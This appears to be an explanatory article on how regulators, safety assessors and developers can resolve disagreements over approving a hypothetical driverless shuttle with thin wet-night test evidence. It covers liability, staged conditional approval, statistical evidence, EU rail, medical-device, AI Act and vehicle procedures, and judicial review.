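| What the regulator did | Under the American rules | In England |
|---|---|---|
| Read the objection and approved the shuttle for policy reasons | Probably immune | A duty is uncertain, and carelessness would be hard to prove |
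| Never read the objection, though no rule required it to | Probably immune, as in *Varig* | Some evidence of carelessness, if it owed a duty |
| Skipped a step the law required | Not immune for that failure, as in *Berkovitz* | Strong evidence of carelessness, but it doesn't create a duty by itself |
| Learned later that the shuttle was hitting people and did nothing | Immune if it had a policy choice about whether to act | *Thames Trains* helps the pedestrian, but *Tindall* makes the claim difficult |

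Reading the assessor's objection can help or hurt the regulator's defence. In America, it helps the regulator show that it weighed the risk, although the regulator may not need to show this. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Gaubert* (1991) that the test is whether a decision could involve policy considerations, even if the official never thought about them. In England, the objection is proof that the regulator knew about a specific gap in the evidence, which makes a decision to ignore it harder to defend.

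Written reasons could also hurt the regulator. Suppose the law allowed approval only if the regulator found that the shuttle met its target in every kind of weather. If the regulator wrote that the wet-night evidence was inadequate but that night workers needed a bus, it would have admitted that it never made the required finding. Under *Berkovitz*, the workers' need for a bus wouldn't protect the regulator, because the law had already settled that policy question.

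The result could be different if the law required only that the shuttle be "acceptably safe". The regulator would then have to decide whether to average the collision rate over the whole service or apply the target to each condition, which looks like a policy choice. If the law specified the calculation and an official got it wrong, the pedestrian would have a stronger argument that no policy was involved.

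As in a claim against the assessor, the pedestrian would also have to show that the regulator's mistake made a difference. A regulator that did not read the assessor's report, but had approved other vehicles despite similar objections, could argue that it would have approved this vehicle anyway.

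## How can a disagreement be resolved?

The court hearing the pedestrian's lawsuits can only decide who pays for the injury. The developer, the assessor and the regulator could have dealt with the wet-night finding earlier, when they planned the assessment, while the assessor was working, or when the regulator decided what to allow. Some laws also provide a formal procedure, but an assessor hired by the developer can rarely start one.

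### Before the assessment

The developer normally takes the first step because it hires the assessor. It should invite the regulator to the meetings too, since the developer's contract with the assessor does not bind the regulator. For one shuttle on one route, a few weeks of meetings would probably be enough.

Most of that time should go on the acceptance criterion. If all three had agreed that the limit of 3 injury collisions per million km applied to each kind of weather, the developer would have known before testing that 9,000 km on wet nights was far too little to show that the system met it. It could have planned other tests or left wet nights out of its application.

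Certifiers want this clarity too. At a workshop in December 2025, notified bodies asked the medical experts who review some of their work to specify the minimum depth of clinical evidence, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Highlights from the 3rd Expert Panels and Notified Bodies workshop* (2025). The experts replied that standard benchmarks would be unsuitable because each opinion depends on the device and its clinical setting. That is a fair objection to one rule for every device, but it gives little help to a developer asking what its own product needs. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would revise medical device law, includes a legal basis for a "structured dialogue" between notified bodies and manufacturers before and after an application. These talks can turn into lobbying, as Tesla's emails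 to the Dutch regulator suggest, so someone should keep minutes that the other reviewers can read.

The terms of reference should also establish that everyone accepts the assessor. On European railways, some notified bodies rejected reports from assessment bodies that weren't fully independent third parties, although EU law allows accredited assessors inside a company. Jovicic (2022), in the EU rail agency's *Clarification Note on the acceptance by a NoBo of the results*, told the notified bodies that this breached their duty to recognise those reports. The guidance isn't binding, and by the time such a dispute arises, the company has already paid for the assessment. The shuttle's developer could avoid such a dispute by asking the regulator to confirm in writing that the assessor is acceptable.

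The parties should list the evidence the assessor will see, such as test logs and camera recordings, and agree on what happens if a supplier withholds some of it. The simplest rule is for the assessor to treat any claim that depends on the missing evidence as unsupported.

### While the assessor is working

The assessor can open an entry in a shared log as soon as it finds a problem. Each entry should give the finding, the reasons for it, the evidence that would resolve it, and a date for the developer's reply. The log doesn't bind the regulator, but a regulator that can read it will learn of the problem months before the final report.

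The medical device workshop showed the problems that arise without such a log. Notified bodies said they struggled when an expert opinion raised broad or ambiguous concerns, because they could not ask the experts what would satisfy them. The experts never heard whether anyone had acted on their recommendations.

Either side can ask for a technical meeting, which might take a day. Notified bodies and experts in the same field now meet routinely during a review. The European Medicines Agency's *Highlights from the 2nd Expert Panels and Notified Bodies workshop* (2025) calls this a significant improvement, but that is the participants' opinion and doesn't show that the meetings made devices safer. For the shuttle, the assessor and the regulator should write down their positions before they meet, so that the most confident speaker has less influence. They may then find that they disagree about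 a fact, such as how far the cameras see in heavy rain, which the developer can test. If they disagree about how much risk is acceptable, the regulator has to decide, because the assessor has no authority to make policy.

If the facts remain in dispute, the developer or the regulator can bring in a second assessor for a few weeks. The regulator should choose the assessor, or at least approve the choice, and should ask a narrow question, such as whether the evidence shows that the system meets its safety target in heavy rain at night.

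A contract could require the developer to follow the second assessor's conclusion, but it shouldn't make the first assessor sign a conclusion it doesn't believe, because the first assessor's opinion would then no longer be independent. The regulator should receive both reports.

### A narrower approval for the shuttle

The regulator can approve the part of the service that nobody disputes and attach conditions to the rest, without waiting for the assessor and the developer to agree. Either the developer or the regulator can propose this, and the conditions bind the operator until the regulator changes them.

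Medical device certifiers, called notified bodies in the EU, have a similar choice. After considering experts' doubts about a device, they can restrict its intended purpose, shorten the certificate's validity, or advise the manufacturer to run follow-up studies or change the instructions, according to a European Medicines Agency (2025) document about a mechanical ventilator.

The shuttle's regulator could divide the service into stages.

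| Stage | What the shuttle may do | Evidence needed to start the stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run in dry weather, day and night, without a supervisor | The dry test record, plus tests showing that it detects rain early and gets passengers safely to a stop |
| 2 | Also run in daytime rain and light rain at night, with a supervisor who can brake | Camera and braking tests in artificial rain of the same intensity |
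| 3 | Also run in heavy rain at night, with a supervisor, at up to 15 km/h and with only two vehicles | Night-time track trials in heavy rain, and an explanation of every time the supervisor had to brake in stage 2 |
| 4 | Run in all weather without a supervisor | Enough evidence about wet nights to satisfy a test that the regulator has set in advance |

Until stage 3, the shuttle may not carry passengers in heavy rain at night. The regulator has to define that exclusion in numbers, for instance more than 4 mm of rain an hour between sunset and sunrise. The exclusion also needs a margin. If the shuttle stopped taking passengers at 2 mm an hour, it could usually finish a trip before the rain became heavy. If the rain gauge failed, the operator would have to assume the rain was heavy.

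A staffed bus could take night workers home in heavy rain without anyone having to overstate the evidence. The staff would cost the operator money, but this would also give the developer a reason to collect the missing evidence.

Conditions can get lost as a file passes between organisations. In the rail guidance, Jovicic tells notified bodies to copy the conditions and limits of use from the assessor's report into their own certification documents. The shuttle's exclusion should also appear in the dispatch software, because a night controller is unlikely to read the certificate.

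A more serious weakness of conditional approval is that the company may never produce the promised evidence. The exclusion addresses this by keeping the shuttle off the road in heavy rain until the evidence arrives. If the regulator had allowed wet-night service on the promise of later studies, pedestrians would have borne the risk if those studies were late. An expiry date would help in that case. The Commission's device proposal would remove the general five-year limit on certificates but still allow time limits in exceptional cases such as conditional approvals, according to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*.

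### What could replace a million kilometres?

Driving 1 million km on wet nights without an injury collision would show with 95% confidence that the shuttles meet the target. At 50,000 km a year in those conditions, this would take 20 years. One injury collision would increase the required distance to about 1.6 million km.

This test would also fail many shuttles that meet the target. A shuttle with a true rate of 1 injury collision per million km, a third of the rate the target allows, has only about a 37% chance (e^(−1)) of completing the million km without an injury collision. A regulator that insisted on mileage alone would probably never lift the exclusion, so it should say at the start what other evidence it would accept.

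Track trials can reproduce dangerous situations more often than they occur on the road. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the shuttle's path once every 1,000 km on wet nights, or 1,000 times per million km. If every failure to stop caused an injury, the shuttle could fail at most 3 times in those 1,000 encounters, a failure rate of 0.3%. By the same rule as before, *n* trials without a failure give a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n* on the failure rate, so the developer would need about 1,000 successful trials with a moving dummy in artificial rain, which a team could complete in weeks.

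The assessor would check that the 1,000 trials vary the pedestrian's clothing, speed and direction, since repeating one easy test 1,000 times would prove little. If pedestrians step out twice as often as the developer assumed, the developer needs 2,000 trials. The trials also don't cover other accidents, such as a car skidding into the shuttle.

The staffed bus could help with the first two problems. If it carried the shuttle's cameras and software but did not let the software control the bus, the developer could count how often people step out on wet nights and how often the software misses them. This would provide realistic data without exposing anyone to a driverless vehicle.

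The developer could also use its dry kilometres as evidence about wet nights. If tests showed that heavy rain at night at most doubles the collision rate, the dry rate would have to be below 1.5 per million km for the wet-night rate to meet the target. Showing this would take 2 million dry km without an injury collision. The developer already has 1.1 million and could collect the rest in about a year at the shuttles' current rate. The factor of two would be hard to prove, because camera tests can measure how much less the shuttle sees in the rain, but not the effect of people running with their hoods up or holding umbrellas in front of their faces.

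Driving more slowly reduces how far ahead the shuttle needs to see. With half a second to react and braking of 4 m/s² on a wet road, it needs about 9.5 m to stop from 25 km/h, but only about 4.3 m from 15 km/h. Any collision would also probably be less severe.

A sensible test for stage 4 would require the track trials, a winter of recordings from the bus and a period of supervised service, because none of these would be enough alone. The assessor couldn't combine them into an exact 95% confidence, but would have to explain how much each contributes. If the supervised shuttles began failing to detect pedestrians that the track trials suggested they would detect, the regulator should restore the exclusion.

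### Formal procedures

If the parties still disagree, their options depend on the kind of product and on who objects.

| Procedure | Who starts it? | What does it decide? | How long does it take? | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rail arbitration | A national safety authority | Whether to uphold the EU rail agency's position | One month, usually after a month of talks | Yes |
| EU medical device expert panels | The notified body, which must consult them about certain devices | Whether the clinical evidence raises concerns | Up to 60 days | No, but the notified body must justify ignoring the advice |
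| AI Act safeguard, for a system that breaks the rules | A national authority that objects to another's restriction, or the Commission | Whether the restriction is justified | Up to six months from notification of the restriction | Yes, on every member state |
| AI Act rule for a compliant system that presents a risk | A national authority | What the company must do to remove the risk | The authority sets the company's deadline; the Commission's review has none | Yes, on the company, subject to the Commission's review |
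| EU vehicle safeguard | A national authority | Whether to restrict a dangerous or non-compliant vehicle | The authority must act without delay | Yes, and the Commission can decide for the whole EU |
| Judicial review in England | Anyone with a sufficient interest | Whether the decision was lawful | The claimant has three months at most to start; the case can take much longer | Yes, on the regulator |

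### Rail arbitration

The EU rail agency authorises trains that run in several countries, and national safety authorities check whether a train suits their own networks. If the agency disagrees with an authority's negative assessment, the two have a month to find a solution. The authority can then take the dispute to the agency's Board of Appeal.

Under the EU directive on railway interoperability, if the national authority wins the disagreement, the agency still authorises the train but excludes the part of the network that received the negative assessment. This is much like excluding wet nights for the shuttle. It suits disagreements about operating conditions because one country's concerns about snow needn't stop the train from running in a warmer country.

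The European Union Agency for Railways' *Guidelines on Arbitration Proceedings Before the Board of Appeal* (2022) require each side to pay its own costs and advise the authority to describe its earlier efforts to reach agreement. For disputes about Europe's common train control system, the Board's registrar refers the case automatically if a month of coordination fails. Automatic referral is probably better because no official has to decide whether to escalate a disagreement with a colleague.

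The Board is part of the agency whose position it reviews, although the law requires its members to be independent. It has only a month, which is enough to judge a well-documented argument but not to run new tests. The guidelines include no figures on how often authorities have used arbitration or how often they have won.

### Medical device expert panels

A notified body must send its review of the clinical evidence to a panel of outside experts before certifying the ventilator whose AI adjusts a patient's breathing. According to the European Medicines Agency's *High-risk medical devices*, this requirement covers implants in the highest risk class and certain other devices that give or remove medicines, including ventilators. Renewals are exempt, and so are modified versions of an existing device if the balance of benefits and risks hasn't changed.

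Screening experts have 21 days to decide whether the case needs a full opinion. They consider how novel the device is, any known health concerns about that type of device, and whether serious incidents have increased. If they want an opinion, a specialist panel has another 39 days to write it. The notified body may ignore the advice, but it must fully justify doing so. Under Article 55 of the medical device regulation, that justification goes to the national authorities, so regulators learn about the disagreement.

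The panels rarely give full opinions. *Second Report on the European Clinical Evaluation Consultation Procedure (CECP)* (Crawford and Loh, 2024) states that notified bodies identified 353 devices of the relevant types in the year to June 2023. All but 36 were exempt, nearly always because they were modifications of existing devices, and the panels chose to give opinions on only four. Use of the procedure has since grown. The yearly totals in the European Medicines Agency's *Chapter 2: Key figures in 2025* and its 2024 equivalent add up to 277 screened applications and 31 opinions from 2021 to 2025, or about one for every nine applications.

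In most of the opinions that Crawford and Loh describe, the expert panels found gaps in the clinical evidence and recommended collecting more data, much as the shuttle's assessor did. No notified body submitted a justification for rejecting the advice in that period. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Follow Expert Panel Opinions Under EU MDR To The Letter* (2023) also reported no challenges as of January 2023. The European Commission lists no annual overview after June 2023, so it is unclear whether notified bodies still follow every opinion.

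This record may mean that the experts give good advice. But notified bodies told the December 2025 workshop that having to justify a disagreement publicly makes them more cautious, and that they often ask manufacturers for extra evidence to avoid disagreeing. Advice that isn't legally binding can therefore have almost the same effect as a binding decision. That is useful if the experts are right, but it could also keep a good device from patients because notified bodies are reluctant to disagree with the panel.

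A panel like this would suit the shuttle fairly well, since the assessor's objection was also about missing evidence. The main difference is that a medical panel reviews a certifier that can block the product, whereas the shuttle's assessor can't.

### Safeguard procedures for AI and vehicles

The AI Act's safeguard procedure applies to products already on the market. Suppose a French authority finds that an AI system controlling a city's traffic lights does not meet the Act's accuracy requirements. Under Article 79, the company gets at most 15 working days to correct the system or withdraw it. If the company does too little, the authority must provisionally restrict the system and notify the European Commission and the other member states.

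If nobody objects within three months, the restriction counts as justified. If a German authority objects, Article 81 requires the Commission to consult France and the company, then decide whether the restriction is justified. That decision settles the disagreement for the whole EU. If the Commission sides with France, every member state must restrict the system. Otherwise, France must lift its restriction.

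Article 82, the rule for compliant systems, would cover traffic lights that meet every requirement but give slow walkers too little time to cross. The authority must first find that the system presents a risk, so a gap in the evidence like the shuttle's might not be enough by itself. If the authority does find a risk, the company must correct it throughout the EU.

Authorities can't use either procedure to enforce the Act's high-risk requirements until December 2027 at the earliest, because those requirements don't apply before then. Negotiators agreed to this postponement in May, and a regulation of 8 July 2026, published in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), made it law. If the law covering a type of product already has an equivalent safeguard, as medical device law does, authorities must use that safeguard instead of these procedures.

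The procedures don't cover the shuttle. The *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) shows that motor vehicles are on a separate list in the Act. Under *Article 2* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), only a few of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk AI in products on that list, and the safeguard articles aren't among them.

Under the EU vehicle approval regulation's article on *National procedures for dealing with vehicles, systems, components and separate technical units*, an authority that finds a serious risk in a road vehicle must require the company to remove the risk without delay. If the company does too little, or the danger is urgent, the authority can restrict sales or order a recall. The Commission can then settle the matter for the whole EU. *Regulation (EU) No 168/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) sets a similar rule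 for motorcycles and requires the Commission to consult the authority that approved the vehicle before deciding whether the restriction was justified.

A separate article of Lexaris' *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), headed "Non-compliant EU type-approval", suits the shuttle's problem better. It allows one country's authority to refuse to recognise another's approval if that approval broke the rules. The approving authority then has a month to withdraw or defend its approval, and if it defends it, the Commission decides. An objector could argue that the law required proof of safety and that 9,000 km on wet nights proved very little, without having to show that the shuttle was seriously dangerous.

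### Appeals and judicial review

If the European Union Agency for Railways refuses a company, the company can ask the agency to review its decision, then appeal to the Board of Appeal. It can also appeal if the agency misses a deadline. According to the agency, decisions based on the Board's findings can be taken to the EU's General Court. Article 44 of the AI Act requires that companies be able to appeal against a notified body's decision, but doesn't specify who hears the appeal or how quickly.

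These appeals help a company that wants its product approved. A pedestrian who thinks the regulator was too lenient would normally need a public-law challenge, called judicial review in England. Claimants there must act promptly and within three months. Someone injured a year after the shuttle's approval would usually be too late to challenge it, but could challenge a new refusal to suspend the service. In the EU's own courts, people have two months to challenge a Commission decision and must usually show that it affects them directly and individually, which few pedestrians could do.

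Judges are also reluctant to overrule a regulator on a technical question. In *Baltimore Gas v. NRDC* (1983), the US Supreme Court upheld the nuclear regulator's assumption that permanently stored waste would release no harmful radiation. The Court said judges should generally defer most when an agency makes scientific predictions within its expertise. If courts treated the shuttle's regulator the same way, the assessor's objection might seem useless.

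But the same Court ruled against the federal vehicle regulator less than three weeks later, in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. The regulator had scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars because it doubted that the belts would work. The Court didn't decide which restraint was best, but it sent the decision back because the regulator had ignored the obvious alternative of simply requiring airbags. A shuttle regulator that never considered excluding wet nights could lose for a similar reason.

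The EU case *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) is closer to a conflict between a regulator and its advisers. The EU had banned an antibiotic in animal feed although its scientific committee had advised that the evidence didn't justify a ban. The court upheld the ban, but held that an authority rejecting such advice must give reasons of at least the same scientific standard. Under that rule, the shuttle's regulator could reject the wet-night finding on the basis of good camera tests, but not just because night workers need a bus. The comparison isn't exact, because the committee was an official adviser, whereas the shuttle's assessor works for the developer.

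Deference protects a regulator that has dealt with an objection much more than one that has ignored it. But even a successful claimant may gain little, because the regulator can often approve the shuttle again with better reasons.

### Delay, compromise and shopping around

Most of the fixed deadlines are short, though developers may still object that the process takes too long. The notified bodies at the workshop complained more about unclear opinions than about the 60 days. They proposed a round of questions before the experts finish, which would add time at first but could keep the manufacturer from running the wrong study.

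It matters who carries the risk while a dispute continues. According to the European Medicines Agency, the notified body may proceed if a medical panel gives no opinion within 60 days. Under the AI Act, a restriction is confirmed if no one objects within three months. For the shuttle, the exclusion should stay in place until the dispute is resolved, because the dry-weather service can run in the meantime and the delay affects only the wettest nights.

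Companies may also try to avoid a burdensome procedure. In *Report on the return of Experience (REX)*, Jovicic (2018) found that railway companies treated fewer than 5% of changes as significant enough to need the full risk assessment process. Jovicic also warned that a shortage of qualified experts encouraged companies to keep classifying changes as insignificant. However, most changes may well be minor, and only 38 of the 115 organisations consulted replied. Regulators of autonomous systems could prevent such avoidance by deciding for themselves which changes need an assessor.

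Safety engineers may worry that people who want an agreement will compromise on safety. Suppose the assessor wants 1 million km on wet nights, the developer offers 9,000, and a mediator suggests 500,000. Even with no injury collisions in 500,000 km, the upper limit on their rate would be 6 per million km, twice the target. The parties can reasonably bargain over the timetable, the number of vehicles or who pays for the staffed bus, but not over what 500,000 km would prove. The log should therefore keep the assessor's finding separate from any deal about the service.

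A developer might also use a second opinion to look for a more lenient assessor, which is a real risk where reviewers differ. According to the Commission's device proposal, there are 51 notified bodies under the medical device regulation, and they and national authorities don't apply the rules consistently enough. A central panel reduces the advantage of choosing a lenient body, because the same experts can review the case whichever one the manufacturer picks. But the panels examine few devices in depth, and according to NAMSA's *Impact on MDR & IVDR Technical Documentation*, the proposal would limit compulsory consultation to the highest-risk implants, so ventilators would no longer need it.

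The shuttle's regulator could reduce the problem without a panel by requiring the developer to submit every assessment it has commissioned, including unfinished ones. If an assessor raised concerns by phone, the developer could still dismiss them before they put anything in writing. The regulator should therefore also ask for the names of all the assessors the developer has hired, and call the ones who left early.
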